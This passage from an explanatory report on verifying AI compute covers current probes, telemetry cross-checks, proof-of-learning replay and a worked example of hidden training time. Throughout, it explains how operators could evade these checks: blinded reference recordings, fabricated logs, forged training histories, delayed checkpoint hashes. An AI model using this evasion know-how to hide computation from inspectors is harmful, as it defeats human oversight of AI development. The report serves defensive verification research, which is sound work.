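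All of the recordings came from one H200, and each contained only one kind of work. Every training recording included at least one complete optimizer update, the clearest sign of training. In a large run, a five-second window might not include one. By the earlier estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model training on 1,000 H100s takes about 4.2 seconds per step. A larger model on the same chips would take longer, so some five-second windows would contain no update.

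This probe responds to changes in current but not to a steady level, so it can't measure how many kilowatt-hours a chip used. Checking the energy readings requires an ordinary power meter, and the comparison has to allow for the on-board sensor's error of about 5 percent.

### Comparing the current with the declared work

The detector that Kimpson fitted only to inference and an idle chip instead tests whether the chip is doing what the operator said it would do. The verifier records the declared work running on the operator's chip and uses that recording as the reference. This approach needs no examples of training, and the verifier doesn't have to guess how somebody might disguise training.

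The study, published on 24 November 2026, used 23.4 hours of recordings. On the day of the main test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training within declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Four were cut off by the end of a recording, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay before a new alarm was 3 seconds. In 47 of the 188, an alarm was already on when the training began, presumably left over from the previous episode, so these 47 are weaker evidence of detection.

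The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm came during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip ran declared inference for only about 28 minutes, with no false alarms, which is too short a time to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At one alarm per 8.35 idle hours, 10,000 idle chips would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour.

An alarm also tells an inspector less than a classifier's result would, because the method flags any undeclared work, whether or not it is AI. The monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation before any accusation.

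The method depends on a trustworthy reference, and Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is flawed. If it leaves out some of the declared work, the failure can be obvious. When idle time was missing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle. Other faults are much more dangerous because nobody would notice them. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but those used to model declared work did not. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. It can also miss training if training takes place while the verifier is making the reference.

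A quiet monitor may therefore be a broken one. Kimpson recommends several precautions:

- Inspectors should witness the reference recording and make sure that no training takes place during it.
- They should record on several days. A reference made from about four minutes of one inference run wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.
- They should run known training from time to time to check that the monitor reacts. The working monitor flagged all of it and the blind one only 0.17 percent.

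The last check has to use training that is hard to recognize. Kimpson found that a faulty monitor can still react to ordinary training while missing training that runs alongside inference. Inspectors who compare a nuclear warhead with a template face a similar difficulty, because they first have to establish that the template is genuine.

The experiment was small compared with anything a regulator would monitor. It used one H200 and one model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. A company that serves dozens of models would need a reference covering all of them, and presumably new recordings whenever it changed a model or its software. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a larger reference.

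### What it costs to be in the room

Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that a probe requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. The probe would also need protection against tampering. Both studies of electrical current used one probe for one GPU, and neither shows whether a single probe could monitor several chips. Recording one chip at Kimpson's sampling rate produces about 35 gigabytes a day, or roughly 10 petabytes a month for 10,000 chips. Inspectors could analyze the recordings on site and keep only summaries, but they would have to trust the computer that makes the summaries.

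Inspectors looking for a large training run wouldn't need a probe on every chip. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and uses 10,000 of them for an undeclared run. If inspectors put probes on 100 random chips, the chance that they all miss the run is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. At the rate Kimpson measured on an idle chip, 100 probes would produce about 12 false alarms an hour, which is still a lot but no longer unworkable. The calculation assumes that the operator can't choose which chips do the training after seeing where the probes are, so inspectors would have to move the probes without notice.

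The same 100 probes could test the telemetry. For each probed chip, the verifier would have both the operator's log and an independent recording, and could check whether work started, stopped and changed at the same times in both. Agreement on a random sample would be good evidence that the rest of the log is accurate, as long as the operator didn't know in advance which chips the inspectors would check.

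## Workload records that must agree with the telemetry

Even authentic and complete readings don't show what work kept the chips busy. Training a large model also produces other records. A scheduler lists which job held which chips, network switches log traffic between servers, and the training program logs its progress and saves the model's weights. The operator controls these records too and could falsify any one of them. But they come from separate systems and cover the same events, so a false account has to be consistent with all of them.

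### Which job held which chips

Shared clusters usually assign GPUs through a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and reserves chips for them. The monitoring tool that Sheinberg and colleagues ran at Princeton copied the scheduler's job list about once an hour and stored it with the DCGM readings, so they could match readings to jobs. A verifier can do the same to find where the two records disagree. If a chip is busy while no job holds it, somebody is running work outside the scheduler. If a job holds a chip that stays idle, the reserved hours overstate the computation. At Princeton, 2.82 percent of reserved GPU time went to jobs that never used their GPUs, mostly jobs longer than eight hours.

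A scheduler entry gives the user, the chips and the start and end times, but not what the program computed. The requested time is even less informative, since only about a fifth of the Princeton requests came within a factor of two of the actual running time. A single reservation can also cover several programs, so an operator could train a declared model for three weeks and a different one in the fourth without giving up the chips.

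### Which chips worked together

Cloud providers have a similar problem, because a customer who rents a block of servers can run several training jobs on them without telling the provider. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) identifies the jobs from network traffic. Switches record the sender, receiver, start time, duration and size of each transfer between servers. GPUs that exchange data presumably belong to the same job, so the method links them into groups. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so one job can look like several groups. The method therefore merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. Using one minute of traffic from 2,880 GPUs, it identified 19 training jobs, which the researchers checked with the people running them.

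Traffic also marks the training steps, because each step ends with a burst in which the chips combine their gradients. On a job with 1,024 GPUs, Jiang and colleagues used these bursts to reconstruct a timeline that was within 0.3 percent of the one from a software profiler. A verifier can therefore count training steps without relying on the training log.

If a declared job used four GPUs in every server and an undeclared job used the other four, the method would merge them because they occupy the same servers. A job that fits inside one server doesn't show up in switch data. DCGM's NVLink byte counts cover that internal traffic, and Sheinberg and colleagues saw regular NVLink bursts in the multi-GPU jobs they examined, but a byte count doesn't identify the chip at the other end. Jiang and colleagues studied a platform built for training, so their results don't show how well the method would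 separate training from a large model served across several servers.

GPU readings can also help check which servers belong to a job. *Minder* (Deng, Shi et al., 2024) reports that servers in the same training job have similar readings from second to second because the software divides the work evenly. ByteDance uses this to find broken machines, whose readings drift away from the rest. A verifier could look for servers that an operator lists under a job but whose readings don't follow the others. Such a server might be faulty or doing other work.

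Faults are useful evidence. ByteDance's training jobs had about two a day on average, and larger jobs had more, so a month on a thousand servers should include dozens of interruptions. Each should appear simultaneously as a drop in activity, a pause in traffic and a training log that resumes from an earlier checkpoint. A month with no interruptions would be a reason to investigate further.

### Logs, code and configuration

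A training log typically lists each step with its time, the number of tokens processed and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. In a normal run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. Anyone could make up such a curve in a few minutes, so the log is weak evidence until the verifier tests it. The step times have to match the bursts of traffic at the network switches, and the verifier can run a saved checkpoint on the stated data to check whether it gets the logged loss.

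In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest further tests of this kind, such as checking that the weights don't jump abruptly between checkpoints and that the model improves with computation roughly as scaling laws predict. They acknowledge that these trends are imprecise, so a small departure proves little.

The code and configuration specify the model's size, the number format and whether the run discards and recomputes intermediate results. A verifier needs all three to convert between model FLOP and executed FLOP. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs training jobs and signs cryptographic hashes of the data, the model and the metrics, so that nobody can later substitute a different file unnoticed. The signature doesn't establish that the code does what the operator claims. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train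 a model but overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. They propose making the operator split the code into a forward pass with its loss, a gradient calculation and a simple update rule. The verifier can then substitute its own gradient calculation and see whether the result changes.

### Accounting for inference tokens

If an operator says its chips were serving customers, the most useful record is the serving log, which lists the model and token count for each request. As with billing records, the verifier can convert the tokens into FLOP and check how much of the telemetry total they account for. Inference doesn't normally recompute anything, so executed FLOP should be closer to model FLOP than in training.

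Baker and colleagues propose testing the log by rerunning a random sample of its prompts and comparing the answers. If a tenth of the entries had invented answers, a sample of 50 would include at least one with 99.5 percent probability. A matching answer shows that the declared model produces that text, but not that the model ran separately for every entry. An operator could answer a request once and log it a thousand times, or log requests whose answers are easy to predict with a smaller model. Baker and colleagues would limit near-duplicates and require the operator to reproduce intermediate results as well as answers. Providers also reuse stored results when prompts begin with the same text, so even an honest log can contain tokens that took almost no computation.

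An operator might instead invent prompts and really run the model on them. That would pass every test, but it would use up the computation the operator was trying to hide.

### Repeating a piece of the run

Checkpoints allow a much stronger test of a training claim, because a verifier can repeat part of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea for ownership disputes and for checking work done by others. Somebody who really trained a model has its intermediate states, which a thief who copied the final weights doesn't. Shavit adapted it for governments. Combined with the safeguards that later work added, it goes as follows:

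1. Before training, the operator gives the verifier a hash of the code, the settings, the random seed and the order of the data. The hash reveals nothing useful but commits the operator to those choices.
2. During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint with the weights and the optimizer's data, and the operator sends the verifier a hash of each one.
3. After training, the verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighboring checkpoints.
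4. The operator loads the starting checkpoint, the data and the code for each segment onto a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
5. The cluster repeats the training in that segment and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint at its end.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the operator has faked 100 of them. Rerunning 30 randomly chosen segments would catch at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If the operator has faked only one, the chance is 3 percent.

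In Shavit's scheme, chips log hashes of the model's weights, which tie the training history to particular hardware. Without those hashes, a successful repeat of the training shows that the checkpoints form a genuine training history, but not which chips the operator used or what else the operator trained.

### Rounding errors

Honestly repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c), and different GPUs add long sums in different orders. These differences grow over many steps. The verifier can either tolerate small differences or make the arithmetic identical everywhere.

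Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, allow gradients to differ up to a limit, which they set by repeating honest training on several kinds of GPU and measuring how far the gradients differed. With fixed settings, the limit wrongly rejected less than 0.5 percent of honest work, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded. In a test that kept evidence only every 2,000 steps, checking added 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. But OVIG is for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, and it doesn't keep the data private in a dispute.

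Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU by computing in higher precision and sharing a record of how the original run rounded its numbers. Their largest model had 117 million parameters. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, instead fixed the order of every sum and trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat a step of that run on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or a CPU and get the same bits.

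Ordinary software on the same 48 chips would have trained about five times as fast, or nearly seven times as fast if we count the time the program spent hashing the model's state after each step. At the speeds in the paper, a single H100 would need about a quarter of an hour to repeat one step and roughly two and a half years to repeat them all, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The run's MFU was only about 5 percent, so a verifier who assumed typical efficiency would have greatly overestimated the amount of training from the chip-hours alone.

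### Forged histories

An operator who wants to hide training has a reason to forge a shorter training history. It could present partly trained weights as the random starting point, or declare one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring starting weights that come from a known random generator and a short seed, so the verifier can regenerate them. An operator could also construct data that push the weights toward a chosen target. Committing to a random data order before training makes this much harder, but it doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the data don't exist yet.

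Random repeats are also likely to miss a single false join between two real histories. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment. The paper reports that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that this effect fades later. The verifier therefore samples the data declared for a segment and looks for the effect in the checkpoint that follows. The checks can take as little as 1.3 percent of the run's computation.

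This test confirms that the model saw the declared data, but it is weak at detecting data the operator left out. Liu and Sharma (2026) raise this objection in *Training Witnesses*. It matters a great deal for compute thresholds, because training on undeclared data uses undeclared FLOP. Repeating a segment of the training detects omitted data better, because extra data change the weights. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristics, not proofs, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two unsolved problems with proof-of-learning, scaling it up and making it robust against cheating.

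### Secrecy and cost

Training data and weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The trusted cluster keeps them from the verifier, but somebody has to build one that both sides trust. For a month-long run on 8,192 H100s, repeating 3 percent of the segments would take about 7,400 chip-days, or roughly a month on 256 H100s. Checkpoints also need a lot of storage. Each one for a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly a terabyte, including the optimizer's data, so a thousand take about a petabyte. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one.

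Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted cluster, because they let an operator prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural starting point, since only a small add-on to the model changes. Full training is far from practical. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about two hours per update, or about two centuries for a million updates.

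Liu and Sharma's own method records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, chains the records with signatures and occasionally repeats an update. It slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. However, the fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine and that the trainer must be unable to copy or alter. This requirement may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they have in mind, but a government hiding a training run would attack that program. *ReplayAudit* (2026) is also meant to reduce the number of repeated updates. It uses sealed records of the loss and the size of each update to decide which parts of a fine-tuning run to check.

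Progress since 2023 has mostly been on fine-tuning and on models with at most a few billion parameters. None of these studies repeats part of a frontier training run.

### Telemetry among six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues set out six ways to verify an international agreement on AI, each meant to work even if the others fail:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
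- analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with repeating declared work
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Ordinary telemetry isn't one of the six layers, because it passes through the operator's software. It would belong to the chip layer if the chips protected and signed their readings. Switch records resemble the network layer, but they come from the operator's switches and contain only the size and timing of transfers. By contrast, the taps that Baker and colleagues propose would capture samples of the data itself. Even between servers, a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

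For now, telemetry fits most naturally in the sensor layer. Baker and colleagues want to do what they call compute accounting, which compares the total computation in a data center with the amount that declared work accounts for. Telemetry can provide a first estimate of the total, which power meters or a current probe like Kimpson's can check. Repeating segments of the declared work can check the declarations.

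### Seven and a half unexplained days

Suppose an operator declares that 8,192 H100s trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 model FLOP. The telemetry shows an average OFU of 0.40, and the work was in BF16, so the chips executed

0.40 × 9.894 × 10^14 × 8,192 ≈ 3.24 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate the run should have taken 22.5 days, but the telemetry shows the chips working at that rate for 30 days, for a total of 8.4 × 10^24 executed FLOP. About 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the total, is unexplained.

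The operator says the run recomputed the whole forward pass to save memory. That would add a third to the work and bring the total to exactly 8.4 × 10^24. (Real figures wouldn't match so neatly because of padding.) But 7.5 days of undeclared work, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, would produce the same total.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same difficulty with a run declared as 10^25 FLOP that executes 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of executed to model FLOP that an operator may claim. A cap of 1 would leave no room for hidden work, but it would forbid recomputation and make training less efficient. Under a cap of 4/3, a verifier would accept this operator's explanation whether or not it was true.

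Other records can do better. If the run used batches of 16 million tokens, it needed 937,500 steps, and the possible explanations would leave different traces:

| What the chips did in 30 days | Steps and time per step | Weights when repeated | Evidence that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run with full recomputation | 937,500 at 2.76 s | Match | Agreement of all the records |
| Declared run, then other work | 937,500 at 2.07 s, then a different pattern | Match | Switch records |
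| Same model trained on 20 trillion tokens | 1.25 million at 2.07 s | Match for the declared part | Step count from switch records |
| A third more data in every batch | 937,500 at 2.76 s | Don't match | Repeated segments |
| Declared run without recomputation, plus a hidden job within each step | 937,500 at 2.76 s | Match | Extra traffic and memory use |

The scheduler log may not help, because a single 30-day reservation is consistent with every row. The checkpoint hashes might settle the matter. If the verifier received the hash of the final weights on day 23, the run can't have needed 30 days. Hashes that arrived evenly over the month are less conclusive, because a hash proves only that the weights existed by the time the verifier received it, and an operator who had planned the deception could have delayed sending it.

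Step times measured at the switches leave less room for other explanations. The two candidate step times differ by a third, about a hundred times the timing error that Jiang and colleagues measured. Steps of 2.07 seconds would rule out recomputation. Steps of 2.76 seconds would support it but not prove it, because the operator could have secretly added extra data to each batch. Repeating a few segments should reveal this.

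The last row of the table is the hardest to exclude. Recomputation doesn't change the weights, so the repeated segments would match even if the operator committed to code that recomputes, ran a version that doesn't, and used the spare 0.69 seconds of each step for another model. But training a second model across many servers would add traffic in every step, because the servers would have to exchange its gradients too. The verifier can also test on the trusted cluster, with the same division of work among the chips, whether the declared run fits into 80 gigabytes per chip without recomputation. If it doesn't, the operator's explanation is probably true. An engineer on the project would also know whether recomputation was switched on, so interviews or whistleblowers could help settle the question.

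The verifier might not need an answer for the European threshold alone, because even 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP is below 10^25. The answer matters if the missing week was used to train a model that had already been trained elsewhere.

### Evidence for each of the five claims

The table lists the telemetry that bears on each claim and the other evidence a verifier would need before relying on it.

| Claim | Telemetry | Corroborating evidence |
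|---|---|---|
| The chip was active | GPU utilization and SM activity | Scheduler entries and network traffic for the same chip and hours |
| It used so much energy | Power readings and the energy counter | An external meter, with a list of everything the meter covers |
| It executed so many FLOP | Tensor activity with clock speed, or running totals of tensor-active cycles | The number format, a calibration with a known load, and declared work that adds up to the total once padding and recomputation are included |
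| Those FLOP were training | Patterns in power, activity and memory over time | Step counts from the switches and committed checkpoints that a trusted cluster can reproduce; for an operator that denies training, serving logs that explain the total and pass a re-run of sampled prompts |
| The record is authentic and complete | Serial numbers, boot times and running totals without unexplained resets | Readings signed on the chip or compared with external probes; sales records, inspections and staff interviews to find unlisted chips |
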